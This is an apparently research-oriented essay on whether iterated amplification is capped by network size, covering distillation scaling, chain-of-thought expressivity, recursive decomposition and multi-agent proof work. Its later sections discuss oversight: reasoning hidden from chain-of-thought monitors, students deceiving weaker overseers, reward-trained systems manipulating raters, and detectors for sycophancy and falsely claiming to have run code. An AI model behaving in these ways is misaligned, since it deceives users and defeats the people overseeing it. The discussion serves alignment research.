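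The post *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* objects that raising capacity can itself cause harm. Suppose a person trains an agent on a reward that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances, and each agent trains a stronger one on the same reward. The goal stays the same, but eventually an agent is powerful enough to push the world into untested circumstances where maximizing the reward is disastrous. The example concerns agents that maximize a reward, and "capacity" in the post covers speed and thinking time as well as network size. A larger student that only answers questions is less alarming, but developers still couldn't assume it was safe just because the smaller one was.

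A larger network can represent every function a smaller one can, because it can copy the smaller network and have any extra layers pass their input on unchanged. So as the network grows, the share of questions on which the best student disagrees with HCH either falls or stays the same.

If all the questions are below a certain length, this share eventually reaches zero, because a large enough network can store every answer in a table. The table needs 1.1 trillion entries for yes/no questions of 40 bits. For questions of 1,000 bits it needs about 10^301, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth raises the cap, but no network in the series matches HCH on questions of every length, because each network is finite and some questions are too long for it. How much larger the network has to be for each extra level of the tree matters most in practice.

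### How much does each level cost?

The permutation task requires little growth. In the earlier example, the network could represent at most 63 applications of the rule σ, so progress stopped at X₅. A larger network could go further by repeated doubling. To apply σ 13 times, it combines σ with itself to get two applications in one step, then doubles again to get four, and again to get eight. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, it moves the item by one application, then four, then eight.

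Combining a rule with itself takes 64 look-ups, one for each item, and a network can do them in parallel. Suppose a doubling and any move that goes with it take two layers. The network then needs two layers for each binary digit of the number of applications, or twelve layers for 63 and fourteen for 127. If developers add two layers before training X₅, X₅ can match its teacher, and two more layers are enough for X₆ to match its own. The student therefore grows by only two layers each time a new level doubles the size of the tree.

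Searching a graph for a path takes more computation. With 1,000 vertices, a person can ask 2,000 subquestions, two for each possible midpoint, so after ten levels the tree has about 10^33 people at the bottom. But the graph has only a million ordered pairs of vertices, so each level contains at most a million different questions. A network could answer all of them for short distances, then use those answers for distances twice as long, and so on. Each answer takes up to 1,000 checks, so ten levels take up to ten billion. That is a lot for a single pass, but tiny compared with the number of people in the tree. A graph with ten times as many vertices would need roughly a thousand times as much work.

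Computing the permanent of a table of numbers may be the case that needs a lot of computation. The best known method takes roughly 2^n operations for n rows, so each extra row adds one level to the tree and doubles the work. If a network performs one operation per weight, ten billion weights are enough for about 33 rows, and a thousand times as many, ten trillion, are enough for about 43.

The table compares the permutation task with the permanent, assuming two layers per doubling, as above, and a matrix with as many rows as the tree has levels.

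| Levels in the tree | Applications of σ the tree can handle | Layers the student needs for them | Operations for the permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,095 | 24 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 44 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 4.3 billion | 64 | about 1 billion |
| 40 | 4.4 trillion | 84 | about 1 trillion |

The required growth also has an upper limit. If a network can imitate the person working alone, developers could in principle build the student by connecting one copy of that network for every person in the tree. All the copies would have the same weights, so the student would have no more information to store than a single copy. But one pass through it would take as much computation as running the tree, which grows about tenfold with every level if each person asks ten subquestions.

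So letting the model grow removes the cap in principle, but on a limited budget it helps only when a computation much smaller than the tree gives the same answers.

### How could one tell which case applies?

A tree of subquestions can certainly shrink if many of them repeat. In the graph example, about 10^33 people answer at most ten million different questions, so a student that works out each answer once and reuses it avoids nearly all of the work.

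When a tree has few repeats, it is harder to tell whether there is a faster way to compute the answer. A determinant has the same kind of tree as a permanent, but row operations compute the determinant quickly. Those operations have little to do with H's subquestions, so someone who studied only the tree would not find them.

Experiments could help where the theory doesn't. Researchers could take a task with known answers, limit the depth of the tree, and find the smallest network that learns to match the tree's answers 95% of the time, then repeat this for deeper trees. If the smallest networks for depths 1 to 4 had 10, 12, 14 and 16 million weights, the growth would look manageable. If they had 10, 20, 40 and 80 million and the doubling continued, a tree of depth 20 would need a network with over five trillion weights.

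Training on the known answers instead of a teacher's would keep errors from earlier rounds out of the measurement. A steep rise in size would still be weaker evidence than a gentle one, because a poor training method could also cause a steep one.

### What does extra size buy in practice?

For language models, the most systematic evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained and distilled models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token.

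When a model with N weights learns directly from D tokens of text, its loss is approximately

E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ.

E is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their training runs. With unlimited data, the term containing D disappears and the loss becomes E + (A / N^α)^γ. The excess over E then depends only on the network's size, which makes it a kind of cap.

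Enlarging the network moves this cap gradually. Suppose that α times γ is 0.3. Doubling the network then cuts the excess loss by about 19%, and making it ten times as large halves the excess loss. No size brings the excess loss to zero. The formula doesn't predict which abilities the model gains with each reduction, and a small drop in average loss might include a large improvement on one kind of question.

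Busbridge and colleagues write a distilled student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a term for how badly the student imitates the teacher. This term shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. They built the formula so that an unlimited student with unlimited data would match any teacher, and the formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, larger students also usually came closer to their teachers.

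As a teacher improves, the predictions of a fixed-size student differ more and more from the teacher's, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to the difference in what the two models can learn, which includes both the functions they can represent and how well training finds them. Two teachers of different sizes with the same loss produce equally good students, so the gap doesn't depend on size alone.

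So a real student might get worse if its teacher moved too far ahead, rather than just stop improving as in the permutation example. But iterated amplification has some protection against this, because the teacher consists of a person and copies of the current student and so can't keep improving for long after the student has stopped. A gap is more likely if developers use a very large tree in each round, such as the one with 85 calls, than if they use a few subquestions.

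Busbridge and colleagues also found that a larger student does best with a stronger teacher. The earlier *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the best teacher's size depends only on the student's size. That study removed part of a language model to make a smaller student, distilled the original into it, and repeated this with teachers of different sizes. Busbridge and colleagues' results indicate that the teacher's loss is what matters, and that size can stand in for it when the teachers are trained in the same way. For amplification, this suggests increasing the teacher's strength and the student's size together.

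As the network grows, the compute needed to train it grows faster. A common rule of thumb for training language models efficiently is about 20 tokens of data per weight. By that rule, a network ten times as large needs ten times as much data, and each token takes ten times as much compute to process, so training takes a hundred times as much compute. Amplification also needs compute to produce the training answers, each of which takes several calls to the larger model.

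All of this evidence comes from students imitating a single model's predictions of web text. No teacher in the study combined many calls, and no student became part of the next teacher. The scaling laws give good reason to expect that a larger student would lose less in distillation, but they can't predict how many levels of an HCH tree a given network could absorb.

### More work before the first written word

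Recent language models can do more reasoning without writing it down than earlier ones could. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has only learned to predict text, and perplexity is another way of expressing its prediction loss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

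This matters for the cap because a distilled student may have to answer without intermediate text. If better base models can solve problems without the written steps they once required, a single pass can do more of the tree's work than before. But perplexity also falls when developers use better data or train for longer, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size. Some of the improvement might come from better use of capacity that earlier models already had.

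Developers can also add steps of computation without adding weights. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. In the permutation task, every doubling is the same operation, so two layers could do all of them if the network ran those layers repeatedly. With ten passes, the two-layer network would be as deep as a twenty-layer network but have a tenth of the weights. Looping wouldn't give the network more room for facts, and the extra passes would still take time.

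According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information reported that OpenAI built its Astra model as a looped transformer. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's architecture improve reasoning without written steps.

Looping makes "fixed size" harder to define, because two networks with the same weights can represent different functions if one runs its layers four times and the other forty. The argument for a cap therefore has to fix the running time as well as the number of weights. A developer who raises only the running time has let F grow, even though the number of weights stays the same.

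The extra room makes oversight harder. Wang and colleagues studied unwritten reasoning because people monitor AI systems partly by reading their chains of thought. They expect this kind of monitoring to become more difficult as models become more capable. In the HCH tree, someone can read every subquestion and reply, but a student that computes ten levels of the tree within its layers outputs only the answer.

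### Making room without a larger network

A student can also come closer to HCH if it has less to do. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2018 that the training questions determine how a model divides its capacity. Christiano has since said he expects developers to train many separate systems with narrower skills, because this seems a better use of capacity.

For the transit question, one student might learn to estimate construction costs, another to predict ridership, and a third to look for risks. F is the same for each of them if the networks have the same design, but each has to agree with HCH on a different set of questions. A network that disagrees with HCH on 10% of all planning questions might have the capacity to agree on nearly all the cost questions if it could neglect the others.

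The scheme limits how narrow a student can be, because the training questions have to include the subquestions. H may be unable to estimate the cost of a tunnel without asking about the local rock, the price of steel and the wages of engineers. Either the student that estimates costs learns all of these subjects, or H sends the questions to other specialists. In the second case, the system grows by adding networks instead of enlarging one. It has several times as many weights as one student, although each call uses only one network.

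Specialization also does little for a student that has too few steps. A nine-layer network that answers only questions about graphs still has nine layers. The theorem about searching a graph already applies to a student with a single task, so removing other tasks wouldn't help.

The other way to save room is to keep facts outside the network. Christiano and colleagues did a simple version of this in their experiments. Each question came with a large context, such as the whole permutation or graph, and one part of the network encoded this context before another part answered questions about it. The system reused the encoding for many questions about the same context, which made training about ten times faster. They expected real questions to have a similar form, such as a short question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document.

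A searchable library could do the same for facts about the world. A student with access to the same pages as the people at the bottom of the tree wouldn't have to memorize them. Its weights could instead hold what it needs to choose and use a page. Developers could also correct an outdated cost by editing the page instead of retraining the student.

Such a store could even hold finished answers. A one-bit answer to each of the 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit questions takes about 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But someone would first have to work out all the answers, and the table grows with question length as quickly as one inside a network would. For 80-bit questions, which are about ten typed characters long, it takes 150 billion terabytes.

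For longer questions, then, a store can supply facts but not the reasoning that combines them. It also has to supply the right facts before the student answers. If the question makes clear which pages matter, a search program can add them to the input, and one pass may be enough. But a planner might learn only from a geological survey that a tunnel needs a special drill, and then have to look up the drill's cost. A student in the planner's place would need a second call after reading the survey.

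## Does keeping the decomposition in use remove the cap?

The cap applies when the student, X, answers alone. Developers can avoid it by continuing to split questions after training, so that users get answers from Amplify(X), or from several levels of it, instead of from X. How far the system can go then depends mainly on how many calls to X the developers can run.

In the permutation example, the student could never handle more than 63 applications of the rule σ. With two calls to X₄ and one look-up, H handles 127. If H passes each half of the question to another H, who also makes two calls, the system handles 255 applications with four calls. With k levels of H, the system makes 2^k calls and handles up to 64 × 2^k − 1 applications.

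| Levels kept | Calls to X₄ | Applications of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63 |
| 1 | 2 | 127 |
| 2 | 4 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 65,535 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1,048,575 |

So the limit is now running time instead of network size. Distillation still helps, because X₄ replaces the lowest four levels of the tree. Without X₄, H would need 64 people at the bottom for 255 applications instead of four calls.

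Developers give up the single, low-compute answer that distillation was meant to provide. During training, the system splits each training question once, but here it has to split questions every time someone uses it. If each person asks ten subquestions, keeping three levels means every answer takes a thousand calls. The wait can also be long, because each call in the permutation task needs the result of the one before. At one second per call, a million applications take four and a half hours. In the transit example, copies could estimate costs and ridership at the same time, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

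Splitting questions in a better way, as in the sixty-call method for permutations, can greatly reduce the number of calls in some trees, and so can reusing stored answers. But if a student can evaluate quantified formulas with 30 variables, a formula with 100 variables still needs 70 levels of splitting, or about 10^21 calls. More generally, if H is a fast program and the number of calls grows only polynomially with the question's length, the whole system does a polynomial amount of work. It therefore can't decide every problem in PSPACE unless small networks are much more powerful than complexity theorists expect.

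With 14 levels, H would also have to split 16,383 questions, which is too many for a person. The 2018 system already has a substitute for H, the model H′, which learned to predict H's decisions. A system that keeps the decomposition would have to keep H′ as well, and H′ would have to split questions and combine replies reliably.

### Splitting a question within a chain of thought

A model that writes a chain of thought can do the work of both H and X. To find where item 5 is after 1,000 applications, it can write down where the item is after 63, read that back, write down where it is after 126, and so on. This takes 16 steps, each short enough for a single pass.

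Writing down a result helps because the result can only move forward through the layers during a pass. Once it reaches the last layer, that pass can do nothing more with it. When the model writes the result down, the next pass takes it in at the first layer and can use every layer to work on it.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds. They proved that a transformer that writes t intermediate steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. The transformer adds up the machine's earlier moves to find its position on the tape, then looks back for what the machine last wrote there.

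If the chain can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the transformer can decide exactly the problems in P. A chain that grows in proportion to the question's length is enough to track five items through a long list of rearrangements, which researchers believe a single pass can't do. A chain that grows with the square of the question's length is enough to search a graph for a path. For a question of 10,000 tokens, that could mean a chain of about 100 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

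*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. A chain of T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer writes the output of one gate at a time, using attention to look up the two earlier values that each gate needs. Chains of polynomial length therefore cover all of P/poly, the class that allows a different circuit for every question length.

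This second result fits a student of fixed size less well. In the proof, the network's position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, contain the information about which gate comes next. The encodings have one entry per gate, so a larger circuit needs a network that stores more. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer keeps the same weights for questions of every length. Only the precision of its calculations has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the combined length of question and chain.

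Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. The transformers could solve the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one number out of five. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the researchers trained another group of transformers to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. That group also did badly, which suggests that the transformers lacked steps of computation rather than information.

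### Can a model learn to write such chains?

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training also has to find them. Training examples have a limited length, and a deep tree may need a chain much longer than any of them.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study this problem with an idealized learner that sees every example up to a certain length and prefers simple solutions. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, if the learner is guaranteed to extend its chains to longer questions, those chains can only solve problems in TC⁰. A single pass has the same limit, so long chains add no power when we require this guarantee.

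Part of the difficulty is finding the right place in a long text. To decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a model would normally write the running result after each bit. It has to know which bit comes next, and it may lose track on strings longer than those in training. Kraus and colleagues used a chain that avoids this problem. The model writes "even, odd, even, odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the string, and the last word is the answer. For 1101, it writes four words and ends on "odd". It only has to compare the number of words with the number of 1s, so it never needs to find a particular bit.

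They trained transformers with 25 million weights on strings of up to 30 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. The transformers that learned this chain stayed accurate at twice the training length, while those that learned an ordinary chain failed. For harder tasks, Kraus and colleagues gave every item in the question its own label, which the model could repeat in its chain to refer to that item. They prove that if the supply of labels can grow with the question, a suitable learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. In practice, a network can only read inputs up to some maximum length, so a finite supply is enough.

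*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) adds that no general formula gives the necessary length of the training examples, because in the worst case that length grows faster than any function a computer program could calculate. The paper does give a bound for transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision, but it is exponential.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) applies the theorem of Kraus and colleagues to sentences such as "either both true and false or true", which can be nested to any depth. Wei concludes that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary can't learn to evaluate all such sentences from finite data, assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain this problem. A program with the rules built in evaluates every sentence correctly.

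This is a reason to leave the splitting to an outer program rather than to one long chain. The program can split a sentence as many times as necessary, and the model only has to combine two truth values at a time. A model can also do similar splitting itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. Each context can stay short even if the whole computation is much longer than any training example.

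### When every call has to be right

Errors can add up even when each call is short. Suppose an answer depends on a thousand calls and each is right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, all the calls are right only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000).

The system could instead make each call three times and use the majority answer. A majority is wrong only if at least two of the three replies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. All thousand steps then succeed about 99.7% of the time, using 3,000 calls.

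But the three calls go to copies of the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that all the copies share one error in ten. A vote can't correct these shared errors, which affect one step in 10,000, so the chance that all thousand steps succeed falls to about 90%. If half the errors are shared, it falls to about 61%, and adding more votes barely helps. In the transit example, a student that habitually underestimates maintenance costs would do so in all three replies.

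Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more flexible vote. Their system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If p is 0.99 and k is 4, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps. A task with a million steps would then succeed about 99% of the time, whereas a model that answered each step once would make its first mistake after about 100 steps on average.

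Voting can also do harm. If the model gives the right answer to a question only 40% of the time, the formula gives that answer less than a 17% chance of winning this vote. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps so small that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Their system also discards replies with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, because these often come with faulty reasoning and could lead several copies to the same mistake.

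Voting can't replace missing steps either. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied longer chains as well as very short ones, using graphs made of two separate paths and treating each step as looking up the neighbours of one vertex. For paths with 100 links, 99 look-ups are always enough to tell which of two endpoints shares a path with the start, but with 49 or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half. They also found that majority voting was ineffective on leading open models when the chains were too short.

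For many real questions, one wrong reply doesn't ruin the answer. A small error in one cost estimate, for example, may not change which transit design is better. But a mistake in how H splits the question can make every reply below that split useless, even if all of them are correct.

### Who does the splitting?

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Their system completed the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models that don't write long reasoning were enough.

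In this system, people did all the splitting. They decided in advance that each call should produce one move, and they gave the model only the information it needed for that move. Meyerson and colleagues say their work is about carrying out a task, and that finding good splits automatically is still an open problem. The result shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but the moves are much easier to separate and check than the parts of a transit plan. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the result fits its theory of how errors spread, but the theory doesn't cover general debate between models, where messages can be persuasive but wrong.

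Other systems let the model decide how to split a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one in which a long input is stored in a programming environment and the model doesn't read it directly. Instead, the model writes code that looks at parts of the input and calls a model on as many pieces as necessary. These calls can make further calls, up to a set depth.

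The table gives scores out of 100 for two models. OOLONG questions depend on almost every line of a long text, and OOLONG-Pairs questions are about pairs of entries. CodeQA questions are about large collections of program files. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call other models.

| Depth | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
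| Model alone | 0.1 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 26.0 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 went from almost zero to 76 on OOLONG-Pairs, although the texts were short enough for it to read at once and most of the calls below the top level went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The average cost per question rose only from 16 to 39 cents. But more than half of the improvement came from writing code, before the model made any calls. OOLONG-Pairs also has only 20 questions, so the differences between neighbouring depths may be partly due to chance.

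Zhang and colleagues found that extra levels often made Qwen3-Coder's results worse, because the model frequently made mistakes in its code and each further level gave it more chances to make them. Keeping more of the decomposition therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer if the model is bad at H's job.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in a test with long reasoning questions. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them without splitting them and 50.6% when it could split them itself. In mathematics, however, splitting lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When they gave the same model hints on how to break the questions down, its score in mathematics rose to 32.0% and its overall score to 65.6%.

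Training can improve this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting tasks and combining the results, which raised its scores on four other tasks by a median of 28%. They concentrated on teaching it to split tasks and make the calls that handle the parts, because answering a subquestion is much like ordinary reasoning. In the 2018 method, this focus corresponds to training H′ rather than X.

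### A thousand agents and one theorem

The largest example so far is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of it in September 2026. Dozens of copies of its Claude model worked for 11 days and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

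Their first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University that helped build the platform, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and AI agents can work on in parallel. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which were ready to work on. A researcher occasionally told the agents which parts to prove first.

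*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. People still supplied the top level of the decomposition. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones towards it. They also provided a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier run, and told one agent to lead and divide the work among the other 999. The agents decided everything below that level, and used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

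No single answer from the model could have contained this proof. The September version has 13 million lines, and the second version is about one-seventh as long. But Lean removed most of the reliability problem by rejecting wrong proofs of intermediate theorems. The agents could lose time to many mistakes without making the finished proof less likely to be correct. People comparing transit designs have no such checker and would need another way to find bad replies.

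The agents could also read each other's notes and build on each other's files, whereas people in an HCH tree exchange only questions and answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle to coordinate as equals over a long time. This favours the strict question-and-answer form of HCH. The article also warns that harmless quirks of individual agents might add up to unwanted results, which is a broader version of the problem with shared errors.

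### Does imitation keep only a snapshot?

Another objection is that imitation captures what a person can do at one moment but not how the person learns. A planner who spends a month studying tunnels gets better at judging them. But a student model trained to imitate the planner keeps the same weights even if it is called a thousand times.

A chess example makes the disagreement precise. Suppose developers train AlphaZero to a rating of 2,500 and stop, then train a transformer on a complete record of how AlphaZero improved up to that point. Could the transformer, with its weights fixed, continue improving to 3,500? Sceptics doubt it, because AlphaZero improves through search, millions of games and repeated changes to its weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce all of this just by continuing a text.

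One answer is that search is an algorithm, and a model can write out any algorithm step by step. A Go board has 361 points, and a model could list the estimated value of a move at each in fewer than a thousand tokens. About 200 positions listed this way fit into a context of 200,000 tokens. This is enough for the model to consider 14 moves, look at 14 replies to each, and correct its estimates for the original position. The theorems about long chains of thought support this answer by showing that a transformer can in principle carry out any such procedure.

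But this search improves the model's judgement of only one position. To become a stronger player in general, the model has to keep what it learns from many positions. It could write notes, which works if the useful lessons are short and easy to find again. If it instead needed to simulate changes to a second network with 30 million weights, writing out the new weights once would take at least 30 million tokens, 150 times the length of that context.

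Developers could add a separate learning algorithm that changes the weights while the system works. The system would then no longer only imitate a person, and what it learned might lead it away from that person's judgement. Iterated amplification already changes the weights in a more controlled way, because each round trains the student on answers that H has put together. But whatever the student learns this way has to fit into its network, so the size limit applies again to everything the system doesn't keep in notes or work out anew.

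## Is HCH the right standard to judge by?

One reply to the argument for a cap is that the cap is real but harmless, because rival methods have the same one. A student of fixed size may fall short of HCH, but so may any other model trained on the same network. For example, if the permutation network can represent at most 63 applications of the rule σ, no data set, reward or training method will get it to 64 in a single pass.

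This reply fits Christiano's stated aim. He wants iterated amplification to produce a system as good as anything developers could make by applying machine learning directly with the same data and computation. He would count it a success if the models could compete with the best being built. If a safer method gave clearly worse systems, competition would push people towards the unsafe ones. He thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method. In 2018, amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

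A fair comparison also has to give both sides the same running time. A rival that runs the network inside a search program should be compared with Amplify(X), not with X alone.

For some tasks, HCH may even be the lower standard. Hubinger points out that if hard problems require flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, a model that imitates the tree will fall short on them too. In the transit example, a network trained directly on ridership records from thousands of cities might pick up patterns that nobody in the tree could put into words.

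But HCH is also a standard for what counts as a good answer. In paulfchristiano's best case, the trained system is as capable as the underlying learner and also follows the person's enlightened judgment, for example as HCH would evaluate it. Competitiveness replaces only the capability half of this standard. A rival method has no true score for transit designs, so it might train on passengers' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained this way may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. The rival's network has the same limits as X, but training has given it different weights.

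### Prediction or reward

Whether amplification reaches the ceiling it shares with other methods may depend on how the student learns from the amplified system. In HCHᴾ, the student predicts what the person would say. In a second version, which paulfchristiano calls max-HCH, the student proposes an answer, the person evaluates it with help from copies of the student, and training teaches the student to propose answers the person rates more highly. In 2016 he wrote that he didn't know whether either version could match its underlying learner, but he guessed that max-HCH probably can and HCHᴾ probably can't.

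The post doesn't explain this guess, but Yudkowsky's 2018 critique suggests a reason. He argued that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than surpassing their skill. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar couldn't tell apart from Shuusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, than to build one that could beat him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. In a network of fixed size, imitation may therefore use up capacity that could have gone into better answers.

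Christiano's approach doesn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to train imitators that make many mistakes without becoming harmful. He acknowledged that they might not be competent enough, and that amplification would have to deal with this too.

He has also described how imitation can go wrong when a learner can't do what its teacher does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks quickly nine times out of ten and fails the other time. A robot can stack them only slowly, but it can fail just as the person does. A robot that always fails then matches the person once in ten tries, while one that stacks slowly never does. The best imitator therefore always fails, whereas a robot trained on a person's ratings would stack the blocks slowly.

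This problem matters most when answers are long. In the permutation task, the answer is a single item, so there is no style to copy. A transit plan has wording, layout and an order of argument, and a student that learns by prediction has to use some of its capacity to copy all of these.

Reward has a different weakness. Hubinger notes that training on approval no longer leads towards HCH in general. The limit of this training is a tree in which people alternate with models that try to win their approval. Such a tree could outperform HCH if the models find ideas that no person would have had, or do worse if they find bad ideas that sound convincing. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits weak systems that are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems powerful enough to imitate well. He expects practical systems to be strong in some respects and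 weak in others, so neither method fits them perfectly.

### An overseer that stops improving

In max-HCH, Amplify(X) oversees X, and it stops improving when X does. In the permutation example, the student stays at 63 applications and the overseer at 127. The overseer can check every answer the student can work out, and can also catch wrong guesses on questions that need 64 to 127 applications. This margin stays the same in every later round, so the cap alone doesn't let the student outgrow its overseer.

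The overseer's advantage over the student is less secure outside such tasks. Hubinger writes that with imitation, the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the student learned to imitate. But the student could become stronger than those systems by compressing what they do, and he thinks it must do so for the method to be competitive. Even an overseer stronger than the student might miss a deception if hiding one is easier than finding it.

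The student may also have learned things that no decomposition brings out. Suppose X has learned from thousands of drawings to recognize tunnels that later leak, but can't explain how it recognizes them. X proposes a cheap design with such a tunnel because cheap designs have earned high ratings. H asks other copies about the rock, the price of steel and the wages of engineers. The copies answer correctly, but none mentions a leak, because H's questions don't draw on the knowledge in their weights that would predict one.

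Christiano's proposed remedy is to give the overseer some insight into the student's thinking, for example by having the student share its weights with a model that produces explanations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a similar idea on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers added an "observer" role to the model and trained it to answer questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. They checked the training answers against the assistant's behaviour. The observer can use the assistant's internal computation as well as its text.

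They then tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as changing an ethical judgment to please the user or claiming to have run code that never ran. The scores below give the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen case of such behaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer that shares the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
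| Assistant, trained in the same way to report on itself | 0.877 |
| More capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant, asked directly without this training | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

So a model can judge another run of itself quite well, and better than larger outside models can. The table may exaggerate the value of shared weights, though. The two outside models trained on the observer's data did worse than one without that training, so the training may have suited them badly. The tests also measure whether the assistant misbehaved, which is a different problem from whether a difficult answer is right. And copies in an HCH tree exchange only text, so an overseer would need an extra channel to see what the student computed.

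Copies of X also have the same blind spots. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits on how often two overseers accept the same false claim. If one accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 20%, between 2% and 10% of false claims get past both, unless their errors tend to fall on different claims. Two identical copies that answer the same question in the same way are at the upper limit, so their agreement adds no evidence. Using another developer's model may not help much, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

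Splitting a question can still help, because the overseer then asks the copies different questions from the one the student answered. If the student misjudged whether a tunnel is safe, asking the copies the same question would probably repeat the mistake, but asking how much water similar tunnels let in might reveal it.

### When a reward model replaces the overseer

Running the full overseer on every answer takes a lot of compute. If training involves ten million answers and each verdict takes 85 calls, the overseer needs 850 million calls. Developers can instead distil its verdicts into a reward model, a network that scores an answer in a single pass, and then train another model, the policy, to get high scores. Christiano and colleagues suspected in 2018 that many important applications would work this way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects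 judges that use little compute to be less accurate than oversight that uses more, and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

The cap then applies to the training signal. Short verdicts don't avoid it, since a one-bit answer can take as much computation as a long one. Errors also do more harm here than in a student that only answers questions, because training rewards the policy for any behaviour the reward model overrates.

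A simple case is a policy that writes n answers, of which the reward model picks the one with the highest score. According to a law that Gao and colleagues found and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates, the true quality of the chosen answer is roughly

d + a√(log n) − b log n,

where a, b and d are constants. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. Quality rises until n is about 500 and then falls. With 70 billion answers to choose from, the pick would be no better than a single answer taken at random. The constants depend on the reward model's size. If a larger reward model halved b, the greatest possible improvement would double.

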